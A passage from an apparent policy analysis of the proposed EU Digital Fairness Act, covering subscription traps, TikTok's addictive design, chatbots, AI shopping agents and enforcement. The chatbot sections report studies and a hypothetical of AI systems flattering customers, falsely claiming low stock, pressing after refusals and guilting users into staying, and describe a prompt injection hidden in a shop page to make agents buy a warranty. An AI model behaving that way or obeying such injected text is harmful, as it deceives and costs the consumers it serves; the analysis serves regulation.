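The calculation also assumes that the same number of readers would start the trial under both systems. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain tested this in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (2022) by randomly offering readers of a large European newspaper trials that either renewed or ended automatically. Between 24% and 36% fewer readers accepted when the trial renewed automatically, apparently because many expected to forget to cancel. Automatic renewal brought in more paying subscribers at first, but over about two years it reduced the share of readers who subscribed at some point by roughly 10%. One newspaper's results won't hold for every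 publisher, but they suggest that publishers could recover part of the loss by attracting readers who now avoid trials.

Technology companies question whether new rules are necessary. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, told the Commission that existing consumer, data protection and digital laws already address subscription traps. The Prime commitment supports this argument for cancellation. The argument is less persuasive for trials, because the law lets a trader treat a customer's silence as acceptance if the trader disclosed the terms clearly at the start.

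In an earlier paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) wrote that reminders before renewal were already standard in the digital sector. If so, a legal duty to send them would change little for most of its members and would mainly affect competitors that send none. DIGITALEUROPE also warned in the paper that bots or malicious people could misuse an online withdrawal function if traders could not require a login or a confirmation link. The risk applies to cancellation too, since a former partner might know enough to end someone's contract. A confirmation email would deal with most such cases. Requiring a login is more of an obstacle, because people often want to cancel services whose passwords they have forgotten.

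Consumer organisations want to go further than the Commission on some points. BEUC wants people to be able to cancel automatic renewals at one month's notice through an easy-to-use button, which would help someone who overlooked the renewal notice and is now committed to another year. It also wants companies to be required to prove that they comply once consumers have reported possible misconduct. Proving this should be easy for a cancellation process, because the company can show every screen and count how many people abandoned the process at each one.

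The DFA could address this without banning all retention offers. In 2023 the FTC proposed that a company should first ask departing customers whether they wanted to hear an offer, and cancel immediately if they said no. It dropped the idea from its final rule the following year. The DFA could use the FTC's 2023 proposal to define a "repeated" attempt, so that a company could ask once but any persuasion after a "no" would be unlawful.

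## Addictive feeds and notifications: TikTok

Someone who opens TikTok for ten minutes and is still watching two hours later may never have decided to stay, whereas Prime members who clicked "End Membership" had already made a decision, which Amazon tried to reverse. TikTok's feed doesn't rely on false claims or requests for money, so none of the known blacklist entries covers it. The Commission is pursuing TikTok under the DSA instead. The DFA would cover such features in a separate article, under which they would stay on for adults who don't switch them off.

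### How feeds and notifications hold attention

When a newspaper or television episode ends, the reader or viewer decides whether to continue. An endless feed loads more material before users reach the bottom, so it never gives them that stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, so viewers have to act to stop watching. In a small experiment with Netflix users, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) found that people watched less per day, and in shorter sessions, after turning autoplay off.

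TikTok's recommender system chooses each video based on what the user has watched and liked before. Many of the videos may be dull, but the next one could be excellent, so the user has a reason to swipe again. Notifications give people who have already put the phone down a reason to pick it up.

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) lists endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and several similar techniques in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*. It considers none of them necessarily unlawful alone, but warns that together they can serve to retain users at the expense of their wellbeing. A blacklist is poorly suited to this kind of problem because each entry describes one practice that is always wrong.

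### Genuine and fake notifications

The blacklist would reportedly ban fake notifications, such as a badge for a message that doesn't exist. The ban wouldn't cover notifications about real events, such as a friend's reply or a new video from an account the user follows, even if the app sends 40 a day and some arrive at two in the morning.

Companies can also time accurate alerts to bring people back. Suppose a user's video receives 12 likes at six in the evening. The app could announce them all at once, or one every half hour until midnight. An authority could argue that the delay creates a false impression that each like has just arrived, but this argument is weak if the alert only reads "Someone liked your video". The entry on repeated requests would apply only if the user had refused notifications and the app kept asking.

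Banning frequent alerts outright would be a crude solution. Fitz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned smartphone users in India to different notification schedules. People who received their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and in better control of their phones. Those who received none saw few of these benefits and worried more about missing something. The best setting for many people may therefore be an intermediate one, such as batched delivery.

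### The Commission's case against TikTok

The DSA requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Article 35). Neither article bans a particular feature. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok under these and other provisions in February 2024.

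The Commission soon succeeded against a related product, TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app that gave users points for watching and liking videos, which they could exchange for vouchers. It opened a separate case in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. TikTok could give up the programme easily because it was only a few months old in Europe, whereas the main feed is the company's core product.

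On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok, which set out the case so that the company can respond and are not a final decision. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as addictive design features. The Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's concern that a constant supply of new videos could push people into "autopilot mode". The Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night.

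TikTok already offered screen-time limits and parental controls. The Commission thought the limits were too easy to dismiss and the controls required too much time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender system. Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* concludes that the Commission wants TikTok to redesign its core features rather than rely on optional controls. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means.

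Two more sets of preliminary findings followed. The second set, in July, concerned the protection of minors (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The third, on 6 November, concerned the "For You" feed. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, for example.

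According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly, stop relying on viewing time to choose videos, and make its controls easier to reach. The change on viewing time would probably matter most. A teenager may watch a video about extreme dieting to the end because it is upsetting, and a system that relies on viewing time will treat this as interest in similar videos. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, but the Commission found it ineffective in reducing how often harmful videos appear. TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

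The Commission has not yet made a final decision on any of the three sets of findings. TikTok can reply first. The Commission could then find a breach and impose a fine, or accept binding commitments as it did for TikTok Lite.

The investigation has lasted nearly three years, partly because the Commission has to judge the quality of a risk assessment and the effect of TikTok's countermeasures. If endless feeds were on a blacklist, an official could prove the breach by scrolling. But a blacklist entry would not require TikTok to stop relying on viewing time or to introduce breaks at night. The DSA allows the Commission to demand changes that fit the service, but only from the largest platforms, which would exclude a mobile game with two million European players.

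### The DFA's rules on addictive features

Article 17 of the DFA would apply to smaller companies too. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that it recognises autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. An engagement streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app, and resets to zero after a missed day. According to Stanciuc, users would be able to disable any feature that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so. Under the second condition, an authority would not need evidence of intent, such as internal emails about encouraging compulsive use. The Commission could add features by delegated act, as it could for the blacklist.

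The rules would cover any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) mentions social media, video platforms, online shops, streaming services, booking sites and online games.

The Commission's highlights, reproduced in EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), describe the switch more narrowly, referring to features that encourage excessive or compulsive "spending", such as persistent prompts. If Article 17 were limited to spending, it would largely not apply to TikTok's free feed. The narrower description is probably a summary aimed at shoppers, since autoplay and endless scrolling mostly take up people's time, and the DFA would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. Parliament and the Council should still make sure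 the text covers both time and money.

Minors would get stronger protection, partly through the KIDS Act, a separate proposal the Commission presented in September 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the DFA and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Ströbele Romero reports that the KIDS Act would ban features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and streaks for children. The DFA would restrict several ways of making money from games, beginning with virtual currencies in Article 14.

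| Feature | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Fake notifications | Banned by the blacklist | Banned by the blacklist |
| Endless scrolling, autoplay and streaks | On until the user switches them off (DFA, Article 17) | Banned (KIDS Act) |
| Virtual currencies in games | Allowed if the trader shows prices in real money (DFA, Article 14) | Off unless a parent approves (DFA, Article 14) |
| Paid loot boxes, which contain random items | Allowed if the trader discloses the odds and lets players disable them (DFA) | Banned (DFA) |
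| Paying to win or progress in a game | No ban reported | Banned (DFA) |

A company can apply different rules to minors only if it knows which users are minors. European Digital Rights (EDRi), where Domínguez de Olazábal works, therefore objects that rules for minors alone would lead to age checks in more places. It would prefer to ban practices that harm everyone for all users, and to add special rules for children only where necessary.

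The switch could change TikTok considerably for adults. Without endless scrolling, the app might show ten videos and then a button for more. Users would also have to tap each video to start it if autoplay were off. But the recommender system isn't among the features named in these accounts of Article 17, so all ten videos could still be about weight loss. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which would help users who choose it.

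The Commission proposed the switch five days after finding TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective. The two positions can be reconciled, because a switch that turns a feature off does more than a button that may slightly change the next few videos. The switch should not protect TikTok in the DSA case, since the DSA would take precedence over the DFA where they overlap. The Commission could still find an optional control too weak for a platform of TikTok's size. For smaller services, however, the switch would be the main protection the new rules offer adults.

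### Who should have to change the setting

Domínguez de Olazábal mainly criticizes the DFA for leaving people to protect themselves against features that companies deliberately design and test. The Commission had considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone, but she reports that it rejected the idea partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had asked for that default for features that encourage people to spend time or money.

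She also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. The consultation was not a representative survey.

BEUC has also called for addictive features to be off by default. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, its statement published the day before the proposal, does not repeat that demand. In it, BEUC welcomed the DFA as a tool to give people back control of their time and money. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, wants the default changed. She told the German news site netzpolitik.org that it is not enough to make users switch the features off themselves.

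Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen defends user choice. She accepts that addictive design can harm adults too, but argues that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks that help them exercise or learn a language. A company can't easily tell whether a streak is motivating someone or making them practise late at night for fear of losing it, so there is a reasonable case for letting users decide. Autoplay also helps people who are cooking or have difficulty using a touchscreen.

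Users could change either default, so the dispute is about people who never do. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users like autoplay and 300 don't, but only one in ten ever changes a setting. If autoplay is on by default, 270 people keep a feature they don't want. If it is off, 630 go without one they like. On numbers alone, the Commission's default is better. But the 630 lose only some convenience, and they will notice that a video hasn't started, which gives them a reason to look for the setting. Some of the 270 may lose an hour of sleep a night, and people on "autopilot" are not thinking about settings. This favours turning off by default any features that are likely to cause compulsive use.

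According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission in the public consultation that existing law addresses the harms. The DSA case gives this argument some support for TikTok, which denies having broken the DSA, but none for services too small to fall under Articles 34 and 35.

### The comparison with cookie banners

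Ströbele Romero warns that the DFA's off switch for addictive features could become the new cookie banner. The comparison comes from Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the DFA for the Greens in the European Parliament. Van Sparrentak told the consumer protection committee on 9 November that the rule would turn into a new "stupid cookie banner", with users having to accept or reject addictive features whenever they visit a website or app. She also pointed out that technology companies had asked for an opt-out, and warned of a "historic mistake".

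The danger depends on how companies present the choice. Virkkunen wants the option to be "very visible", and a company could achieve that with a pop-up on every visit or with a permanent button beside the feed, which would not interrupt users.

An opt-in rule could produce more pop-ups. Cookie banners exist because websites generally need permission before they use tracking cookies. If endless scrolling were off by default, TikTok would have the same reason to ask users to turn it on, and to ask again after a refusal. The blacklist entry on repeated requests could limit this. Under an opt-out rule, a company has little reason to ask and more reason to make the off switch hard to find. Domínguez de Olazábal also fears inconvenient controls, and expects companies to later cite people's frustration as an argument for weakening the law.

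### Evidence on defaults and time limits

Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults in areas such as health, consumer choices and the environment. On average, people chose an option considerably more often when it was the default, though the effect varied widely. These results suggest that most TikTok users would be unlikely to find and use an off switch, although the studies did not test TikTok's feed.

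Apple's rules on tracking offer a closer comparison. Before 2021, iPhone users who didn't want apps to track them for advertising had to turn tracking off in their settings, and by industry estimates no more than about a third of users had. Apple then required every app to ask first, and by most estimates a majority of users refused. People who leave a setting alone therefore don't necessarily agree with it.

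Few families use optional parental controls. Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used the app and about 200,000 parents used its supervision tool, or roughly one parent for every 100 teenagers.

Time limits can work for people who want them. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them a tool for limiting their own use of particular phone apps. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced their time on social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. If participants raised a limit, the change took effect the next day, although many could postpone the limit for a while. Participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, so other people might be less willing to set a limit.

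TikTok's own limit for teenagers had much less effect. In 2023 it introduced a 60-minute daily limit, on by default for users under 18, but they could continue by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that became public in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, average use in TikTok's tests fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A protective default achieves little if users can dismiss it in seconds, and the Commission objects to TikTok's screen-time tools for the same reason.

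An off switch would be similarly weak if the feature later turned itself back on. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, because the apps returned to the profiled feed when users reopened them. The court relied partly on the DSA's ban on deceptive interfaces. Article 17 could avoid such disputes by requiring that a feature stay off until the user turns it on again. It could also require services to ask new users once, with neither answer preselected, whether they want endless scrolling and autoplay. This would reach people who never open the settings menu, and those who like the features could still choose them.

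## Chatbots and AI shopping agents

Feeds and pop-ups influence customers through their layout, but a chatbot can flatter or pressure them with words alone, and its wording may differ every time. The DFA's main rules on manipulative design concern "online interfaces", so their effect on chatbots depends largely on whether they extend to conversations. AI shopping agents use an AI model to search, choose or buy on a consumer's behalf. A dark pattern may sway the agent on a page that the consumer never sees.

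### Whether a chatbot is an online interface

EU law already defines "online interface" broadly. The DSA's definition covers any software, including websites, parts of websites and apps. The current CPC Regulation adds that the software must be run by or for a trader and give consumers access to the trader's goods or services. A shop's chatbot meets both definitions, and the DFA would need unusually narrow wording to exclude it.

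The ban in Article 10(1) also covers "operating" an interface, which a company does when it lets a chatbot answer its customers. The preamble to the DSA, which has similar wording, mentions manipulation through an interface's "functionalities". A trader could still argue that Article 10(1) covers the chat window but not the sentences in it. If a court agreed and treated the replies as ordinary sales talk, the older tests for misleading and aggressive practices would apply, and the authority would have to link each reply to a transactional decision.

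In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot, which had wrongly told a grieving passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision has no force in Europe, but the UCPD should lead to much the same result because it does not require proof of intent.

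### A conversation with a shoe shop's chatbot

Suppose a woman training for her first ten-kilometre race asks a shoe shop's chatbot for running shoes under €80. The chatbot calls her training plan impressive and recommends a €140 pair as the choice of "serious runners like you". It adds that only two pairs are left in her size, although the shop has 60. She buys the shoes but declines a subscription for new insoles at €9 a month. The chatbot urges her to subscribe four more times, with a new reason each time, before it shows the payment link.

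The stock claim is the simplest part, since the blacklist would reportedly ban false low-stock claims. But if the ban covers only claims made to hurry the customer, the shop could reply that the language model made up the sentence and nobody chose it. The authority should then ask for the shop's written instructions to the model. A line such as "mention limited stock when the customer hesitates" would prove that the shop meant to hurry customers. Without such a line, the authority could still use the test for misleading practices.

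A shop chatbot that keeps trying to sell insoles to a customer who has declined them fits the blacklist entry on repeated attempts to reverse a decision better than many pop-ups do, because the customer clearly said no. The shop might argue that the chatbot never repeated itself, since each message contained a new argument. That defence would fail if the entry covers repeated attempts even when the wording changes.

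The chatbot's praise is neither false nor a request, and human shop assistants flatter people too. An authority would have to show under Article 10(1) that the praise manipulates customers, perhaps by comparing the chatbot's sales with those of a plainer version, much as the florist's tests compared two layouts.

Recommending a more expensive pair is probably lawful if the price is clear, because people expect a shop to promote its own goods. But they may expect neutral advice from a general chatbot that doesn't belong to a shop. Since 2022 the UCPD's blacklist has banned search results that conceal paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking. It is debatable whether a chatbot's answer counts as a "search result", but the Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA supports the view that it does.

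Customers also tell chatbots things they would never enter in a search box. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that vulnerability online depends on a person's situation, such as financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness, and that companies infer these weaknesses from behaviour. A customer who tells a chatbot that she has just lost her job reveals such a weakness directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 13 of the DFA would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. It covers only prices, so it would not stop the chatbot from changing its tone or recommending a loan.

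Proving that a chatbot misleads customers takes more work than proving that a shop uses a pre-ticked box, which a screenshot can show. A screenshot of a chat records only one conversation, and the shop can call a false claim in it a rare error. An official could repeat the same conversation 200 times and count how often the chatbot makes a false claim about stock levels. If it did so in 50 of them, the shop would struggle to call the error rare. The shop's own chat records would show how often real customers received such claims.

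### Experiments on manipulative chatbots

*DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, tested 14 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. The researchers looked for six behaviours: favouring the developer's own products, encouraging the user to stay, flattery, claiming human qualities, producing harmful content, and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while supposedly only rewording or summarising it). Other language models judged the answers.

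On average, 48% of the answers contained the behaviour being tested, ranging from 30% to 61% across models. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and flattery the least, at 13%. Llama 3 70B encouraged users to stay in 97% of the relevant tests. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so the 48% does not measure how often they occur in ordinary conversations. The models were general chatbots without instructions from a shop. If a company tells its chatbot to increase sales, the chatbot might show these behaviours more often, or less often if the company also gives it accurate stock data.

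All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have released several generations since, so the percentages are more useful for showing which behaviours occur than for ranking today's chatbots.

Developers can also produce such behaviour by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with and praised almost everything they wrote. The company attributed this partly to training that gave too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings. A rule that required proof of intent would not cover cases like this.

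*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) analysed 1,200 farewells to chatbots on popular companion apps, which offer friendship or romance. In around 40% of cases, the chatbot answered with an appeal to guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or a similar tactic. In experiments with American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

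The DFA would make a chatbot's pleas to stay easier to challenge by treating continued use of a service as a transactional decision. But a single plea is not a "repeated" attempt, so the blacklist entry might not apply. The off switch in Article 17 would reportedly cover "certain AI interactions", which could work for unprompted messages. It is less clear how a switch would address a chatbot's clingy personality, unless the company had to offer a plainer one.

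### Experiments on AI agents

Researchers have also tested AI agents on the designs that work on people. *SusBench* (2025) injected code into 55 real consumer websites to add nine common types of dark pattern, then set 313 tasks on the altered sites. The vast majority of the 29 human participants did not notice the additions. The five agents, which were among the best then available, had much the same weaknesses as the people. Both were particularly susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, but resisted more obvious designs. Luguri and Strahilevitz found a similar pattern in people with their data protection offer.

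*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested six agents with three language models on imitation shops, streaming services and news sites, built so that researchers could turn each dark pattern on and off. A single dark pattern succeeded 41% of the time on average.

In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Cuvin, Zhu and Yang found a higher rate using 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks from real websites. Dark patterns steered leading agents to the wrong result in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. Warnings in the agents' instructions and separate safety models did not reliably help.

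Much of the gap between 41% and 70% probably comes from the choice of tasks and designs, and neither figure is the failure rate for a normal shopping trip. The finding about larger models is more worrying because it suggests that greater ability alone won't solve the problem. But developers have changed both the models and their safeguards since 2025, so regulators should have the tests repeated on current agents before relying on these results.

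*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers an explanation for the failures. It tested 16 types of dark pattern on six agents. Four combined a general model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) with browser-control software, and the other two were built specifically for using computers. The agents often failed to recognise a dark pattern, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. People often abandon a task when a website becomes frustrating. An agent's persistence would help it get through Amazon's old cancellation pages, but may also lead it to accept an unwanted extra just to reach the payment page.

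### The rights of consumers who use an agent

The Commission promises consumers "clear rights when using an AI agent to buy products on their behalf", according to its highlights as reproduced by EUbusiness. According to Busch and colleagues' collection, the DFA would impose transparency duties concerning AI agents. Busch considers these rules especially important and explains that they should keep consumers in control of automated purchasing decisions.

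A spending limit or an approval step before payment would give consumers such control. These measures protect people from an agent that exceeds its instructions, but do less to protect them from a shop that misleads the agent into a purchase that violates those instructions.

Busch had described the underlying problem four months before the proposal, in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. EU consumer law assumes that a human makes the purchasing decision. For example, a trader must ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, usually by clicking a clearly labelled button. Whether an agent can do this for the consumer is unresolved. If it can't, the consumer is not bound by the order, and a shop that receives 1,000 agent orders a day could not rely on any of them. Some agents order through a direct connection between computer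 systems, where there is no button to click.

The paper cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. Busch therefore sees more danger in regulating too late than too early, since the EU passed its platform laws only after a few companies dominated the market.

### Deceiving the agent and deceiving the consumer

Article 10(1) refers to interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate "consumers", and an agent is not a consumer. CERRE warns that EU law protects people from dark patterns but offers no equivalent protection for the agents acting for them. This gap matters more for some designs than for others.

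Suppose an agent has to buy a particular €129 printer. The shop's page has a pre-ticked box for a €19 warranty, and the agent leaves it ticked and pays €148. If the blacklist covers pre-ticked add-ons, the authority does not have to show that the box influenced anyone, so it makes no difference that only software opened the page. The buyer could probably also reclaim the €19 under the Consumer Rights Directive.

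A shop's page could also contain hidden text telling AI agents that delivery within the EU requires a €49 warranty. This is a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions for an AI model in material the model reads. The text cannot deceive a human visitor, and none of the known blacklist entries clearly fits it. An authority could argue that the shop still distorted the consumer's economic behaviour, since the buyer paid €49 more than necessary, and that Article 10(1) does not require the consumer to have looked at the page. That argument is reasonable, but the shop would answer that the legal test for manipulation is its effect on the average consumer, who would have seen nothing unusual.

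If the DFA's provisions on agents do not settle whether deceiving a consumer's agent counts as deceiving the consumer, Parliament and the Council could specify that it does. But they would need to protect honest shops from badly built agents. A shop that states its prices clearly should not have to pay because an agent misread €129 as €12.90. The rule could cover text aimed at agents and pages that would mislead a reasonably competent agent.

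The law is clearer if the agent's provider does the steering. A marketplace's agent might favour the marketplace's own brand, which CERRE identifies as a risk because the consumer may not notice. The provider is a trader dealing with a consumer, so the DFA's ordinary rules would apply to how it presents the results. In practice, though, a consumer who sees three suggested printers doesn't know which ones the agent left out.

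When an agent buys the wrong thing, the consumer can often return it under the 14-day right of withdrawal, though perhaps at their own expense. But the right does not cover flights, or hotel rooms and concert tickets for specific dates, which are among the purchases people may most want to delegate. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses. A consumer whose agent booked a non-refundable hotel room in the wrong city would therefore have to rely on their contract with the agent's provider.

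### How much an approval step would help

In their first assessment of the proposal, Sibony and colleagues left open whether it can deliver a high level of consumer protection on AI agents and personalised prices. Busch is more optimistic, at least about the aim of keeping consumers in control. How well that control protects consumers depends largely on what they see when they use it. If an order includes a warranty but the agent's summary reads "Printer, in stock, €148", the buyer may approve the warranty without knowing about it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, human supervision helped agents avoid dark patterns, but it demanded mental effort and could narrow people's attention to the agent's actions. Someone who has to approve 15 purchases a week is likely to stop reading the summaries closely.

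An approval request should therefore list every item, recurring charge and departure from the buyer's instructions. CERRE also proposes building information duties, consent and redress into the technical protocols that shops and agents use to communicate. Shops could be required to send the price of each extra and the date of any renewal in a standard format. The agent could then compare €148 with the printer's €129 price and remove the warranty, however the page was designed. This would address preselection and hidden information, two of the designs that worked best on agents in *SusBench*. A shop could still send false data, but an authority could prove that from the transaction records more easily than it could prove the effect of a misleading layout.

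## Enforcement against platforms and the size of fines

A shop's transaction records help only if an authority asks for them, and which authority asks will depend mainly on how many countries the practice reaches. Suppose Garnet, an invented clothing marketplace based in Singapore, tells shoppers across the EU that coats are almost sold out when its warehouse is full. A woman in Ghent buys one, sees the same message a week later and complains to the Belgian consumer authority. Her complaint could lead to a Belgian case, a joint case by authorities in several countries or, under the Commission's proposals, a case brought by the Commission itself.

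### A case in one country

The CPC Regulation of 2017, which has applied since January 2020, gives every national consumer authority a minimum set of powers. The Belgian authority could demand stock records, make test purchases and inspect any premises in Belgium. It could also find out who is behind a website by asking domain registrars and banks, a power that appears in the European Commission's 2016 *Proposal for improved regulation*.

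Once the authority had proved the claim false, it could accept Garnet's promise to stop, order it to stop, or fine it. For purely national cases, the UCPD requires only that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, so the maximum fine varies by country. Poland allows fines of up to 10% of a company's turnover. Germany leaves most enforcement to consumer associations and competitors, who ask civil courts for injunctions.

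As a last resort, an authority can restrict access to a website. France used such a power in November 2021, when it told search engines and app stores to stop listing Wish, an American marketplace where inspectors had found many dangerous products. France's Constitutional Council upheld the power in 2022. A false message about stock levels would hardly justify such a step, at least for a first offence.

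A Belgian order protects only consumers in Belgium. Garnet could remove the message from its Belgian pages and keep it everywhere else, much as Epic's 48-hour rule applied only to Dutch players. If Garnet were based in Ireland, the Belgian authority could ask the Irish authority to act. The Irish authority would normally have six months to do so, but it may have other priorities. The *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026) from Euroconsumers, a group of national consumer organisations, criticises the wide gaps between active and passive authorities. *Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (2026), from the retail association EuroCommerce, argues that action by single countries leads to forum shopping, in which companies choose the country that suits them best.

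### A coordinated case

If the same message appears on Garnet's pages in other countries, the authorities can work together. Under the current CPC Regulation, a practice is a "widespread infringement" if, roughly speaking, it involves at least three member states. It becomes a "widespread infringement with a Union dimension" if it harms, or is likely to harm, consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, together accounting for at least two thirds of the EU's population.

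That means 18 countries with about 300 million people. A German-language shop that sells only to Germany and Austria would not qualify. A practice found in every member state except Germany, France and Italy would not qualify either, because the other 24 have only about 240 million people in total. Garnet, which shows its message everywhere, would qualify easily. The DFA uses the same term, although the revised CPC Regulation could change the thresholds.

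When the Commission suspects an infringement of this size, it notifies the national authorities, which investigate. If they confirm the suspicion, they launch a coordinated action, with the Commission as coordinator. The authorities agree on a common position and send it to the company, which can offer commitments. These can include changing its practices and compensating consumers, according to the European Commission's web page *Consumer protection cooperation regulation*.

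If Garnet offered too little, each authority would have to act in its own country. Twenty authorities might issue 20 decisions, and Garnet could challenge each in a different court. The Commission could not take over, because it currently helps coordinate such cases but cannot enforce the rules directly (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026).

Consumer organisations can start the process by sending the authorities an alert. BEUC and its members had done so 11 times since 2020, according to BEUC's *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025). The authorities do not have to tell them what happens next. Euroconsumers warns that this silence can help obstruct private lawsuits. For example, Garnet might ask a judge to wait for the outcome of talks that the organisation suing it knows nothing about.

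EUbusiness reports that the revision would set deadlines for the main steps of a coordinated case and improve the coordination of penalties, including when authorities collect fines in different countries. BEUC expects it to give organisations that submit alerts a larger role.

### A case taken by the Commission

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 30(4) of the DFA would let the Commission investigate and take enforcement action against widespread infringements with a Union dimension, using the procedure in Chapter III of the new CPC Regulation. The Commission would issue one decision valid for the whole EU, instead of 20 national decisions. Garnet could challenge that decision before the EU's General Court.

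The Commission could not do this with a directive, because a directive binds member states rather than companies. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), a woman had signed up for an English course at a Milan railway station and changed her mind a few days later. An EU directive provided for a right to cancel, but Italy had not yet written it into national law, so the Court of Justice ruled that she could not rely on the directive against the company. Similarly, Garnet cannot break the UCPD itself, only the Belgian, Dutch or Polish law that implements it. A regulation would give the Commission a rule that binds Garnet directly.

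Before the proposal, Isabelle Pérignon, the Commission's director for consumers, wanted "if possible indeed a regulation", partly as a basis for more enforcement powers, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *A Growing Stakeholder Divide on the DFA*. *EU mulls change in key consumer protection law to strengthen enforcement* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission wanted these powers for the biggest cross-border cases.

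The Commission's phrase "legal precondition" is slightly too strong. The European Central Bank supervises large banks partly under national laws that implement EU directives, because the regulation that gave it this task requires it to apply them. In theory, the Commission could apply the 27 national versions of the UCPD in the same way. But a single decision against Garnet might then need 27 legal analyses, and EU judges would have to interpret each national law.

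Changing a directive into a regulation would also limit what the Commission could enforce. In the Shein case, the authorities relied on four directives, and the DFA would turn only one of them into a regulation. National authorities would presumably still enforce the rules on contract terms and the right of withdrawal, so a similar case could be split into two investigations.

The Commission's powers might extend beyond the DFA, however. COM(2026) 1120 would amend seven existing regulations, according to the full title given in its explanatory memorandum. They cover the rights of air, rail, bus and sea passengers, air fares, and discrimination against customers from other EU countries. The amendments are probably meant to let the Commission enforce these laws too, including the 2008 regulation that bans pre-ticked insurance on flights.

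### Who would choose the route

According to the highlights that EUbusiness reproduces, the Commission could take large-scale cases with a major impact on consumers across the single market. It would not have to take all of them, and the highlights leave open who would select them. The Commission probably would. Under EU competition law, national authorities can no longer pursue a case once the Commission opens its own, and the DSA has a similar rule for the largest platforms. Alternatively, national authorities could refer cases to the Commission, which would help an authority that lacks the staff for a case the size of Garnet's.

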